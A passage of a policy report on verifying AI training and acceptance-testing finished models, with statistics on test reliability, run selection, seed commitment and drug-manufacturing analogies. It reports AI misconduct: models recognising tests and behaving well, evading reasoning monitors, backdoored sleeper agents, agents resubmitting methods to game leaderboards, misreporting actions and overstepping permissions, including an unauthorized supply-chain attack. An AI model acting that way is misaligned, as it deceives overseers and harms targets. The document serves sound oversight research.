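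A perfect proof that the developer followed the declared recipe cuts the risk to 5 percent. Replaying more segments cannot reduce it further, because the remaining risk lies in the recipe itself. The one maze agent in 512 that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found pursuing a different goal would have had a training record as valid as those of the other 511.

The proof is more useful against unwanted traits that were planted deliberately. A verifier who could read all the data would have a good chance of finding the flawed code that gave the *Sleeper Agents* models their backdoor. If the developer also trained on examples missing from the declared data, a segment that used them would fail its replay, provided the verifier chose that segment. The sales assistants in *Training Natural Schemers* are a harder case, because a verifier could replay every step of their training, read all the data, and find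 no example of a model behaving differently when unobserved.

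## Testing each finished model

An acceptance test looks for the bad runs that proof of the recipe cannot rule out.

### What the test has to specify

An acceptance test needs at least six parts. The example below is for a model that should not help people break into computer systems:

| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The model does not help users attack systems they have no right to enter |
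| Prompts | 300 requests, drawn at random from a much larger pool |
| Samples per prompt | One answer, at the temperature customers will use |
| Judge | A second AI model labels each answer, and people check some of the labels |
| Pass mark | At most 3 harmful answers |
| Held-out portion | 150 of the prompts, which the developer has never seen |

A finished model needs several tests, because each test measures only one property. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, obeying restrictions, deceiving users, and reasoning about how a test works, and it includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Each property needs its own prompts and pass mark. Having many tests makes the pass marks harder to set, because good models sometimes fail a test by chance. If a model must pass 20 independent tests, and each wrongly fails 5 percent of good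 models, 64 percent of good models will fail at least one.

The held-out prompts guard against training on the test. A developer who knows the prompts can include them in the safety data, even by accident, and the score then measures how well the model learned those prompts. The Turkish developers' refusal check had a milder form of this problem because it shared a template with the training data. Comparing a model's failures on the two halves of the test can expose this kind of training. If a model fails on nine prompts and the halves are equally hard, all nine will fall in the held-out half by chance only about once in 500 tests.

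### The operating curve

With a fixed number of trials and a fixed pass mark, the chance of passing depends only on how often the model really fails. If the model fails each trial independently with probability p, and passes with at most c failures in n trials, then

Pr[pass] = Σ<sub>i=0..c</sub> C(n, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup>

Plotting this chance against p gives the test's operating curve. The table compares the example test with a stricter one of the same size and with one ten times larger:

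| True failure rate | At most 3 failures in 300 | No failures in 300 | At most 60 failures in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | over 99.9 percent | 74 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 93 percent | 22 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 65 percent | 5 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 2 percent | 15 percent | 0.2 percent | 53 percent |
| 3 percent | 2 percent | 0.01 percent | under 0.1 percent |

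A test that allows 3 failures in 300 trials rejects a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent about a third of the time, and passes a model with a 2 percent rate about one time in seven. Requiring zero failures in 300 trials rejects nearly all models with a 2 percent rate, but also a quarter of models with a rate of only 0.1 percent. Running more trials makes the test more reliable. With 3,000 trials and a limit of 60 failures, it passes nearly all models with a 1 percent rate and rejects nearly all with a 3 percent rate.

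The formula assumes 300 different prompts, and repeated answers to fewer prompts can't replace them. Suppose a model always fails on 3 percent of the prompts in the pool and never on the rest. If the tester draws 30 prompts and collects ten answers to each, one bad prompt produces ten failures, so the model passes only if the draw contains no bad prompts. The chance of that is 0.97<sup>30</sup>, or 40 percent, compared with a 2 percent chance of passing with 300 different prompts.

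### When one model changes its answer

Repeated answers also matter because a model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. To measure how common this is, Larsen (2026, *The Instability of Safety*) gave 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four open models of 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1, and another AI model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

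Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label. The weights never changed, so this variation is within one model and doesn't show how much other runs of its recipe would differ. Some of it came from answers on the borderline between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Much of the instability was also in requests for copyrighted text. Of 112 such requests, 89 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

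To see how misleading a single answer can be, Larsen compared small samples from one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, with the most common label among all five answers at the same temperature:

| Answers per prompt | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 percent | 95.1 percent | 92.8 percent | 90.3 percent |
| 3 | 99.7 percent | 97.4 percent | 96.0 percent | 94.8 percent |

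These figures are somewhat inflated because the small sample is part of the five answers it is compared with. When all temperatures were pooled, one answer agreed with the majority of the 20 answers in 92.5 percent of cases. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

That advice suits a tester who wants the right label for each prompt, but the most common label can be the wrong thing to measure. A model that gives full help in 4 of 20 attempts is labeled as refusing, even though an attacker can ask again. Larsen saw full help at least once in 454 combinations of model and request. For these, an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get full help, and no more than five in 69 percent of cases.

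The number of answers sampled per request should therefore depend on what the tester wants to learn, and finding requests that ever succeed takes many. If a model helps with a request 10 percent of the time, one answer has a 10 percent chance of showing it, three answers have a 27 percent chance, and ten have a 65 percent chance. Reaching 95 percent takes 29 answers.

For the average failure rate, fresh prompts are better than repeated answers. Let v<sub>prompt</sub> be the variance of the failure rate across prompts and v<sub>answer</sub> the average variance of a single answer around its own prompt's rate. If a tester collects N answers, k for each prompt, the variance of the estimated average is

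(k·v<sub>prompt</sub> + v<sub>answer</sub>) / N

which is smallest when k is 1. Extra answers are worth collecting for this purpose only when the tester has run out of suitable prompts.

Testing a model at temperature 0 makes it look steadier than it will be for customers who use a higher temperature. Even at temperature 0, between 5 and 12 percent of requests got mixed labels, partly because of rounding in the processors. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73 percent of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18 percent.

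### Errors by the judge

The judge also adds noise. Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the answers inconsistently for 9 of the 154 requests to which the Qwen model gave five identical answers. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1 percent of the answers that both labelled. Of the 30,453 answers that Llama labelled refusals, Claude labelled 940 (about 3 percent) as full help.

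A judge's error rate of 3 percent hardly matters when a model fails half the time, but it matters in the example test, which has to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of refusals, a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent appears to fail 2 percent of the time, and its chance of passing falls from 65 to about 15 percent. If the judge instead misses half of the harmful answers, a model that fails 2 percent of the time appears to fail only 1 percent of the time and has a 65 percent chance of passing.

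People therefore need to check the labels, especially on the failures, because a few failures determine the outcome. In the jailbreak experiment, the automatic judge counted nearly twice as many failures as the human labellers.

### Attacks found on another model

Testers usually have jailbreaks that worked on earlier models and can retry them with little effort. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks found in previous testing no longer worked and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past the model's safeguards.

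Each finished model needs a new search for attacks because the old attacks were tuned to an earlier model. Chang and colleagues found that the best attack template stayed the best in 67 percent of pairs of models that shared a base model, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different pretraining runs.

Some of this disagreement is noise, since each template's score rests on only 5 to 24 prompts. But when one template beat another by more than 20 points on the first model, the order still flipped 8.9 percent of the time on a model from another pretraining run, compared with 0.05 percent on a model with the same base.

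An old attack that still works is good evidence of a weakness in the new model. If all the old attacks fail, the tester learns much less, because the new model may be most vulnerable to a combination of template and request that had little effect on the previous model. Developers also tend to train against known attacks, and the resulting resistance may not extend to new ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own red-teaming.

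The same variation can help identify which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took two models from each of 75 pretraining runs, post-trained with different seeds, and correctly matched all 75 pairs by which prompts got through. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they found the right run 98 percent of the time. An inspector without access to the weights might use such a pattern to check which base model a product was built on, though the experiment covered only small models with the same kind of post-training.

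### What a pass is worth

The operating curve gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate will pass. A regulator needs to know the chance that a model that passed is unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe models were among those tested.

Suppose 20 percent of the models that come to the test are unsafe. The test catches 80 percent of these and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. These are roughly the rates of the 300-trial test if unsafe models fail 2 percent of the time and safe ones 0.5 percent. Of every 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe and 40 of them pass, while 800 are safe and 720 of them pass. The unsafe share of the models that pass is

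40 / (40 + 720) = 5.3 percent

The test cuts the risk to about a quarter of what it was. It also fails 240 models, of which 80 are safe.

With the same test, a pass means more or less depending on where the models come from:

| Unsafe share before the test | Unsafe share of models that pass |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent |

A second test helps only if it catches unsafe models that the first one misses. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes are unrelated, the unsafe share of models that pass both is 1.2 percent. If both tests miss the same unsafe models, for example because those models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the share is 5.8 percent, slightly higher than with one test, because the second test removes only safe models.

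### Tests that changed a release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not release the model to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on reporting its work to the user.

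Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks by itself and gave up less readily. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that stops at every obstacle stays within its limits but does little work. A pass mark based only on staying within limits would favour such a model, so usefulness needs to be tested too.

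According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the decline. It could decide against the launch before finding the cause, because a test of the finished model can reject it whatever went wrong in training. The case does not show how much runs of one recipe vary, because OpenAI may well have changed the recipe between the two models, and Jain's statement gave no pass mark or number of trials. OpenAI also set the pass mark and ran the tests itself.

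Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the release of GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. This time, an outside test led to changes in the model before release. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI, tested an early variant on a benchmark of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the variant refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, while earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them.

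SecureBio had tested that variant without OpenAI's separate biology classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers on, the product refused every request. Testers therefore have to specify whether an acceptance test covers the model alone or the whole product. A test of the whole product would have missed that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared, and those refusals are the only remaining barrier for someone who disables or evades the classifiers.

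SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused every request. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed the fault SecureBio found, but it is weaker evidence about the model's refusals in general, because OpenAI made the change after seeing the model's results on this benchmark. Testing new prompts of the same kind would show whether the fix also works outside the benchmark.

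### What tests miss

A test result applies to the situations tested, and two reasonable tests of the same property can disagree. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise, and OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will go beyond its intended target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

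The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite order in a different simulation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Both results can be correct, but a regulator would have had good reason to reach opposite conclusions about which model was safer on this point, depending on whether they had only OpenAI's test or only the Institute's. OpenAI later added to its system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

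Random testing almost never finds rare triggers. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 300 random prompts have a 0.03 percent chance of including such a prompt, and testers would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 percent chance. The same model would misbehave about ten times in ten million customer requests. Testers who know what kind of trigger to expect can do much better. In the experiment that retrained GPT-4.1 to behave well, for example, a tester who tried system prompts about coding would have found the remaining bad behaviour quickly.

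Small risks per action add up over long tasks. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overstepping its permissions in each action, independently of the others, it will do so at least once in about 1 percent of 10-action tasks and 39 percent of 500-action tasks. This agent would pass the 300-trial test with 10-action tasks 65 percent of the time. Testing on long tasks would reveal the problem, but each trial takes more computing time and is harder to judge.

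There is also evidence that models become less consistent as tasks get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of several reasoning models into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They then calculated

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

for general-knowledge and science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. A handful of long trials is therefore a poor guide to what the next one will bring. Combining several attempts reduced the variance, but Hägele and colleagues note that this may be impractical when an agent's actions can't be undone. They could apply the measure only where the right answer was clear, so it does not cover open-ended goals or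 hidden aims.

If a model recognises the test, the p in the operating curve is its failure rate under test conditions, which may be far below the rate in use. More trials only make the estimate of that test rate more precise. For example, if a model has a true failure rate of 10 percent but recognises nine out of ten test prompts and behaves well on those, it fails 1 percent of the trials and has a 65 percent chance of passing the 300-trial test.

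As their training went on, some OpenAI models mentioned more often that they were being tested, and the trend may be continuing. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Testers can look for such signs in a model's written reasoning, but the card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read this reasoning.

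## Choosing among runs, seeds and test results

The estimate that 5.3 percent of passing models are unsafe assumes that the developer trains a model, tests it once and accepts the result. But a developer can follow the recipe exactly and still choose which seed, data order, checkpoint or test result to present. The proof that the chosen run followed the recipe would be valid, and the test result would be genuine, but a verifier could not tell from either how many runs and results the developer had discarded.

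### Selection in ordinary practice

Most selection of this kind is not cheating. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that the seed is a setting like the learning rate, so a developer who wants a good model should try several seeds and keep the one that does best on validation data. Of the 85 language processing papers he examined, 12 did this. He considers it riskier to use a single fixed seed, as 24 of the papers did, partly because the result understates what the method can achieve.

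Picking the best of several runs is sound advice for someone who needs one good model. It doesn't suit a verifier who wants to know how reliable the recipe is, because the best run is a poor guide to a typical one.

Developers can also choose among the checkpoints of a single run, though some researchers rule this out in advance. For example, *LODESTAR* (2026), which presents a method for picking answers from retrieved documents, reports three runs that differ only in the data seed. It uses the final checkpoint of each and makes its detailed comparisons on the run with the middle score. Repeating a run with the same seed moved the score by 0.0010, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.0054. Presenting the best of the three runs would have added only about 0.005 to a typical score of 0.53.

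*ufakzeka-karar* (2026) describes a Turkish decision model whose developers trained every recipe with three seeds and chose seeds and checkpoints on 255 questions kept separate from the test. Because retraining after seeing test results weakens the test, they fixed the protocol for the released version in writing before they had any of its data, code or runs. They published the selection rule and its result with the code.

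Commercial incentives can encourage companies to publish only their best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers. The organisers had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. In the researchers' simulation of this practice, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. The variants probably differed in more than the seed, but picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result whatever made the variants differ.

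A dishonest developer could go further and choose the data order deliberately. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that order alone could change what small classifiers learned.

### Testing one model until it passes

Suppose again that 20 percent of models are unsafe, and that the test catches 80 percent of those and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe models. A developer whose model fails simply tests it again, up to three times in all, and reports only the pass. If the errors in the three tests are unrelated, an unsafe model passes at least once with probability

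1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 percent

and a safe model with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 percent. Of 1,000 models, about 98 unsafe ones and 799 safe ones end up with a pass, so the unsafe share is

98 / (98 + 799) = 10.9 percent

| Tests allowed per model | Unsafe share of models that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 percent |
| 2 | 8.3 percent |
| 3 | 10.9 percent |
| 5 | 14.4 percent |
| 10 | 18.2 percent |

With unlimited attempts every model eventually passes, and the share returns to the 20 percent it was before testing. The rise is smaller if the test makes the same error each time, for example because an unsafe model recognises the test.

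A developer can get a similar advantage by choosing among different tests of the same property. If an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, it has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one.

AI agents have already tried resubmission. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, agents invented training methods to reduce alignment failures, and each team's results went onto a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to search the records of all 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

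Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a method that the study reports. The low rate is mildly reassuring, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. The monitor could also read the agents' reasoning, whereas a regulator has no comparable record of a company's private tests.

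The monitor's instructions list reporting the best of many seeds as cheating, although Bethard recommends choosing the best seed. The two positions are compatible because a developer can legitimately choose a model by its score on one set of questions and then report its score on another set. Reporting the same score that guided the choice is cheating.

### Retraining until a run passes

A developer whose model fails can instead train a new one from the same recipe with a new seed. This is much better than retesting, because the new model has its own chance of being safe. A run passes the test with probability

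0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 76 percent

so the developer needs about 1.3 runs on average. The unsafe share of the models that pass is 0.04/0.76, or 5.3 percent, however many runs came before.

This holds only if test errors are independent between runs. Suppose the developer adds the failed prompts to the training data before retraining, which raises an unsafe model's chance of passing from 20 to 60 percent. Then 14 percent of passing models would be unsafe.

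Even when the errors are independent, the discarded runs are evidence about the recipe. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the recipe is worse than assumed and gives an unsafe model in half of its runs. The worse recipe would fail the test in 45 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for the assumed one. If the developer had four failures before a pass, the verifier's conclusion should depend heavily on whether they know about them:

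| What the verifier knows | Chance that the recipe is the worse one | Chance that the passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The first run passed | 15 percent | 7 percent |
| Some run passed, after an unknown number of attempts | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| Four runs failed and the fifth passed | 69 percent | 14 percent |

A developer who hides the four failures therefore makes the released model look nearly twice as safe as the full record justifies. The harm extends to later models if the developer reuses the recipe because this model passed.

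### Taking the best of many runs

A developer with enough computing power can train many models and release the one with the highest safety score. Suppose the true score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement noise adds another 3 points. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

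1.87 × √(σ²<sub>between</sub> + σ²<sub>noise</sub>) = 7.9 points

The part of this gain that reflects a better model is, on average,

σ²<sub>between</sub> / (σ²<sub>between</sub> + σ²<sub>noise</sub>)

which is one half here. The released model is really about 4 points better than an average run, and the other 4 points are luck that would disappear in a second test.

| What the developer does | Expected gain in measured score | Expected real gain |
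|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best of 5 runs | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Keeps the best of 20 runs | 7.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Tests one model 20 times and keeps the best score | 5.6 points | none |

Selection can therefore make a released model safer, and a regulator who banned it would lose that benefit. The regulator needs a score that played no part in the choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result for each failure overstates the method's effect, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. For further tests, they picked the leading method that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then measured it with open-ended audits that had not influenced the choice.

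A search that favours high safety scores also tends to end close to any limit on refusing harmless requests, and noise may decide whether the winner passes. In a separate experiment on a model with 72 billion weights, the evaluation rejected an agent's submission for refusing too many harmless requests only if the whole 95 percent interval for its refusal score lay above 1.005. The winning submission's interval began at 1.004. The evaluation rejected 90 others, 84 of them at least partly for refusing too much.

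The real part of the gain is an improvement only in the property that the test measures. Suppose 5 percent of runs produce a model that recognises the test and gets a top score for that reason. A developer who releases a single run has a 5 percent chance of releasing such a model. A developer who trains 20 and releases the top scorer has a 64 percent chance, which is the chance that at least one of the 20 is such a model. Choosing from more runs makes it more likely that the released model scored well by fooling the test.

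### Seeds that the developer cannot choose

One remedy is to compute the seed from the training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud use the formula

s = H(H(d<sub>1</sub>) ∘ H(d<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ H(d<sub>a</sub>) ∘ s<sub>rand</sub>)

where d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>a</sub> are the training examples, H is a cryptographic hash function, and ∘ joins strings end to end. Public generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed, so a developer cannot tailor the examples to an order that they already know. A verifier can recompute the seed from the examples' fingerprints without seeing the examples themselves.

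The last term, s<sub>rand</sub>, is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud include it so that developers can run several experiments on the same data, but it allows about 4.3 billion seeds. Training with every seed would be infeasible, but computing the data order for a seed takes little compute, so a developer could examine many orders before picking one. Removing the number would not solve the problem, because adding a blank space to one example would also produce a new seed.

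The stronger remedy uses a random value that does not exist until the developer has committed to everything else:

1. The developer publishes fingerprints of the data, code, settings and any starting weights.
2. The verifier supplies a random value.
3. Both sides compute the seed by hashing the fingerprints together with that value.
4. The developer trains with that seed, and a later replay of segments confirms it.

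*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses this order of events to prove a model was trained correctly without disclosing the data or the weights. The developer publishes a commitment to each example, sorted in a fixed order, and only then takes random bits from a public, timestamped source to set the order of training. Where no such source exists, the developer can use the root of a Merkle tree built from the committed data. This has the same weakness as the earlier formula, because a developer can alter the data slightly until the root gives a seed they like.

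Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, compute the seed by hashing the developer's identity with the previous block of a blockchain, a public ledger to which blocks of records are added in sequence. Nobody can predict the seed before that block exists, so a model the developer trained earlier with another seed fails the check. Including the identity prevents one developer from presenting another's run as their own.

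Two governments may not want either side to supply the value. Each can instead publish a hash of a secret random number. Once both hashes are public, the governments reveal their numbers and hash them together to produce the value. Neither side controls the result, but the one that reveals second could withhold its number if it dislikes the outcome, so the agreement would have to treat that as a failed attempt.

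Fixing seeds in this way leaves three gaps. First, a developer who dislikes a finished model can ask for another seed value, or wait for the next block, and train again. Second, because of rounding, a long run does not repeat exactly even with the same seed, so a developer could repeat one approved run several times and keep the model they prefer. Third, a new seed cannot undo choices the developer made before the procedure began. If a company post-trains an existing base model, the verifier can fix the seed for post-training but not for the pretraining run.

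In reinforcement learning, the developer cannot hash the training data in advance. The verifier's value could still determine the random numbers the software uses to pick each token, but a replay would also require the recorded answers.

### A register of runs

The remaining gaps concern runs that the verifier never hears about, so the developer has to record every run. Before training starts, the developer would open an entry for the run in a register, with fingerprints of its data, code and settings. They would later add the outcome, including any test failures and whether they stopped the run early.

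The random value makes such a register partly self-enforcing. If the verifier gives out a value only when a developer opens an entry, a model from an unregistered run has no valid seed and fails the check of its history. If the register showed four entries with failed tests and then a fifth with a pass, the verifier would use the last row of the table above instead of the second.

Reruns with the same seed are harder to exclude, because several copies of a run could share one entry in the register. Developers could mostly prevent this by publishing each checkpoint's fingerprint as soon as training produces it, since they would have to pick one copy early, before knowing how any of them would turn out. A developer could still delay publication until the copies finish, so the register needs dates, and the verifier needs an estimate of how long a run should take without such a delay.

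A register does not stop a developer from training privately to learn how a recipe behaves. This is legitimate research, and it gives the registered run no direct advantage because that run starts with a new seed. But a developer who sees 20 private runs go badly and then registers a new run that passes has concealed the same kind of evidence as before. Only monitoring computing power could reveal the private runs, and even that would be difficult for small post-training runs.

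Existing practice offers partial models. Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard permanently publish every score it gives, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time per company. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method, including the objective, data and settings, before training. The system froze the description before any result existed and posted it with the score, so the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. A second monitor compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

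Companies might object that a register would expose their failed experiments to competitors. Fingerprints hide the contents of an entry, but the verifier would still see the number of runs and their results. A register open only to inspectors would limit the exposure, but the public would then have to rely on the inspectors.

### Fresh test items and a limit on attempts

A verifier can use a register to count the attempts, but the test also has to stay meaningful from one attempt to the next. The tester should therefore draw new prompts from a large hidden pool for each attempt and retire any the developer has seen. Even without seeing the prompts, the developer can learn from repeated scores which changes help on them, so the tester should also replace the hidden prompts after many attempts.

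Retesting an unchanged model still gives it an advantage when the prompts are new, because each new set may happen to be easier. Drug makers face the same temptation to retest when a batch fails, and regulators have written rules on when retesting is allowed.

When an unchanged model is tested several times, the simplest rule is to add the results together. Suppose a test allows at most 3 failures in 300 prompts, and unsafe models fail on 2 percent of prompts and safe ones on 0.5 percent. Three attempts give 900 prompts and a combined limit of 9 failures. About 1.5 percent of unsafe models and 98 percent of safe ones would pass, so about 0.4 percent of passing models would be unsafe. Counting all three results makes a pass stronger evidence of safety than a single test does, whereas reporting only the best one makes it weaker.

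Alternatively, the regulator can announce a fixed number of attempts and tighten the pass mark. If a model gets three attempts and passes if any one test has at most 2 failures, an unsafe model has a 17 percent chance of passing, close to the 15 percent for a single attempt with 3 failures allowed. A safe model has a 99 percent chance of passing, up from 93 percent with the single attempt. This can take up to three times as many prompts, and the calculation is valid only if the regulator sets the number of attempts before the first test.

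## How medicines and aircraft combine process control with tests of each unit

Drug makers also have to prove that a procedure works and that each unit it produces is good. Their regulators usually require evidence of both, and aviation regulators have similar requirements. Where regulators accept process evidence in place of a test, their reasons show how far the same could apply to AI.

### How a drug maker validates a process

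Manufacturers make medicines in batches, and a batch corresponds roughly to one training run. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants evidence that a process can consistently produce good batches. Its *Process Validation* guidance (2011), which it still lists as final, divides validation into three stages.

In the first stage, process design, the manufacturer defines the process and studies what makes its results vary, such as different lots of an ingredient, different operators or the conditions in the room. Much of this work happens in a laboratory or a small pilot plant. The FDA warns that manufacturers need to understand how well these small-scale processes represent commercial production. AI developers would face the same problem if they used small replicas of a large model.

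In process qualification, the manufacturer checks the building and equipment, then makes full-scale batches with its normal staff and procedures. A written protocol sets the tests, sampling plan and success criteria in advance. The manufacturer takes more samples than it will in routine production, and it can't leave out a result without a documented scientific reason. It must normally complete this stage before it sells the drug.

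Continued process verification lasts for as long as the manufacturer makes the drug. Staff track measurements from every batch, along with complaints and reports of side effects, to find sources of variation that the earlier work missed. To change the process, the manufacturer has to justify the change in writing and may have to repeat some of the design and qualification work.

The 2011 guidance sets no minimum number of batches. In the early 1990s, the usual minimum for a new drug was three consecutive batches. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier for training runs, three good batches show only that the share of bad ones is below 63 percent. Three batches can be enough only because the manufacturer also has the design studies and many measurements from within each batch.

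Measurements also give more information than a count of passes. Suppose a tablet must contain 90 to 110 percent of its labelled dose, and 20 batches average 100 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The limits are then more than six standard deviations from the average. If the batches follow a bell curve, well under 1 in 1,000 fall outside the limits, even allowing for the uncertainty of estimating from 20 batches. With only a record of 20 passes, the upper limit on that share would be 14 percent.

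The bell curve describes ordinary variation in mixing and weighing, but it doesn't account for a batch where someone left out an ingredient. The one maze agent in 512 with a different goal was an outlier like that batch, so precise measurements of the other 511 would not have predicted it.

### A test for every batch

Batches of a medicine must still be tested after the manufacturing process has been validated. *Testing and release for distribution*, a US rule (eCFR, as of August 2026), requires a laboratory to confirm before release that each batch meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. The manufacturer must write down how it takes samples and how many, and show that its test methods are accurate and reproducible. It must reject any batch that fails, but may reprocess the material, which then has to meet the same standards.

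Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if the drug would pass every test. The FDA's reason is that testing alone cannot adequately assure quality. Laboratories test only a small sample of each batch, and some faults are hard to detect in a sample.

The FDA therefore asks for especially careful process control when the manufacturer cannot readily measure the property it cares about, such as microbial contamination, or when nobody can fully characterise the product or identify well-defined measures of its quality. The second description seems to fit language models. In both cases, manufacturers must set limits on the operating conditions and monitor the process as it runs.

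### When heat records can replace the sterility test

Injections have to be sterile, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special testing requirements* calls for appropriate laboratory testing of every batch that a manufacturer sells as sterile. In the usual test, a laboratory puts the contents of some units into a nutrient medium and waits to see whether anything grows. The manufacturer can't sell those units afterwards.

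The accepted target for heat-sterilised injections is at most one chance in a million that a living microbe remains, according to *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, the country's official compendium of drug standards. A test of samples cannot come close to checking this. If a share f of the units is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, the chance that at least one of the 20 is contaminated is

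1 − (1 − f)<sup>20</sup>

| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 20 samples include one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 88 percent |
| 1 percent | 18 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 in a million | 0.002 percent |

A laboratory would need to test about 3 million units to have a 95 percent chance of finding contamination that affects one unit in a million. Testing every unit in a batch of 100,000 would use up the batch and still find nothing about 90 percent of the time. The real test is even less sensitive because not every microbe grows in the nutrient medium. Sadowski and Langille, two specialists from the drug industry, call the sterility test "severely limited" as statistical evidence.

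Heat offers better evidence because microbes die at a predictable rate. At a fixed temperature, each period of D minutes kills nine tenths of the survivors. If a unit starts with N<sub>0</sub> microbes, the expected number alive after t minutes is

N = N<sub>0</sub> × 10<sup>−t/D</sup>

Suppose a unit starts with 1,000 heat-resistant spores and D is 1.5 minutes at the chosen temperature. After 13.5 minutes, the expected number of surviving spores has fallen by a factor of ten nine times, from 1,000 to 0.000001. This meets the target of one in a million without a laboratory having to test a million units. Engineers can check the calculation by putting known numbers of heat-resistant spores into a fully loaded steriliser, with temperature sensors inside sample units.

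The calculation depends heavily on the temperature. For typical heat-resistant spores, a 10 °C drop makes D ten times longer, so a 1 °C drop makes it about 26 percent longer. After the same 13.5 minutes, the risk per unit would be about 70 in a million instead of one in a million. Twenty samples from that load would pass the sterility test more than 99.8 percent of the time, but the temperature record would show the problem immediately.

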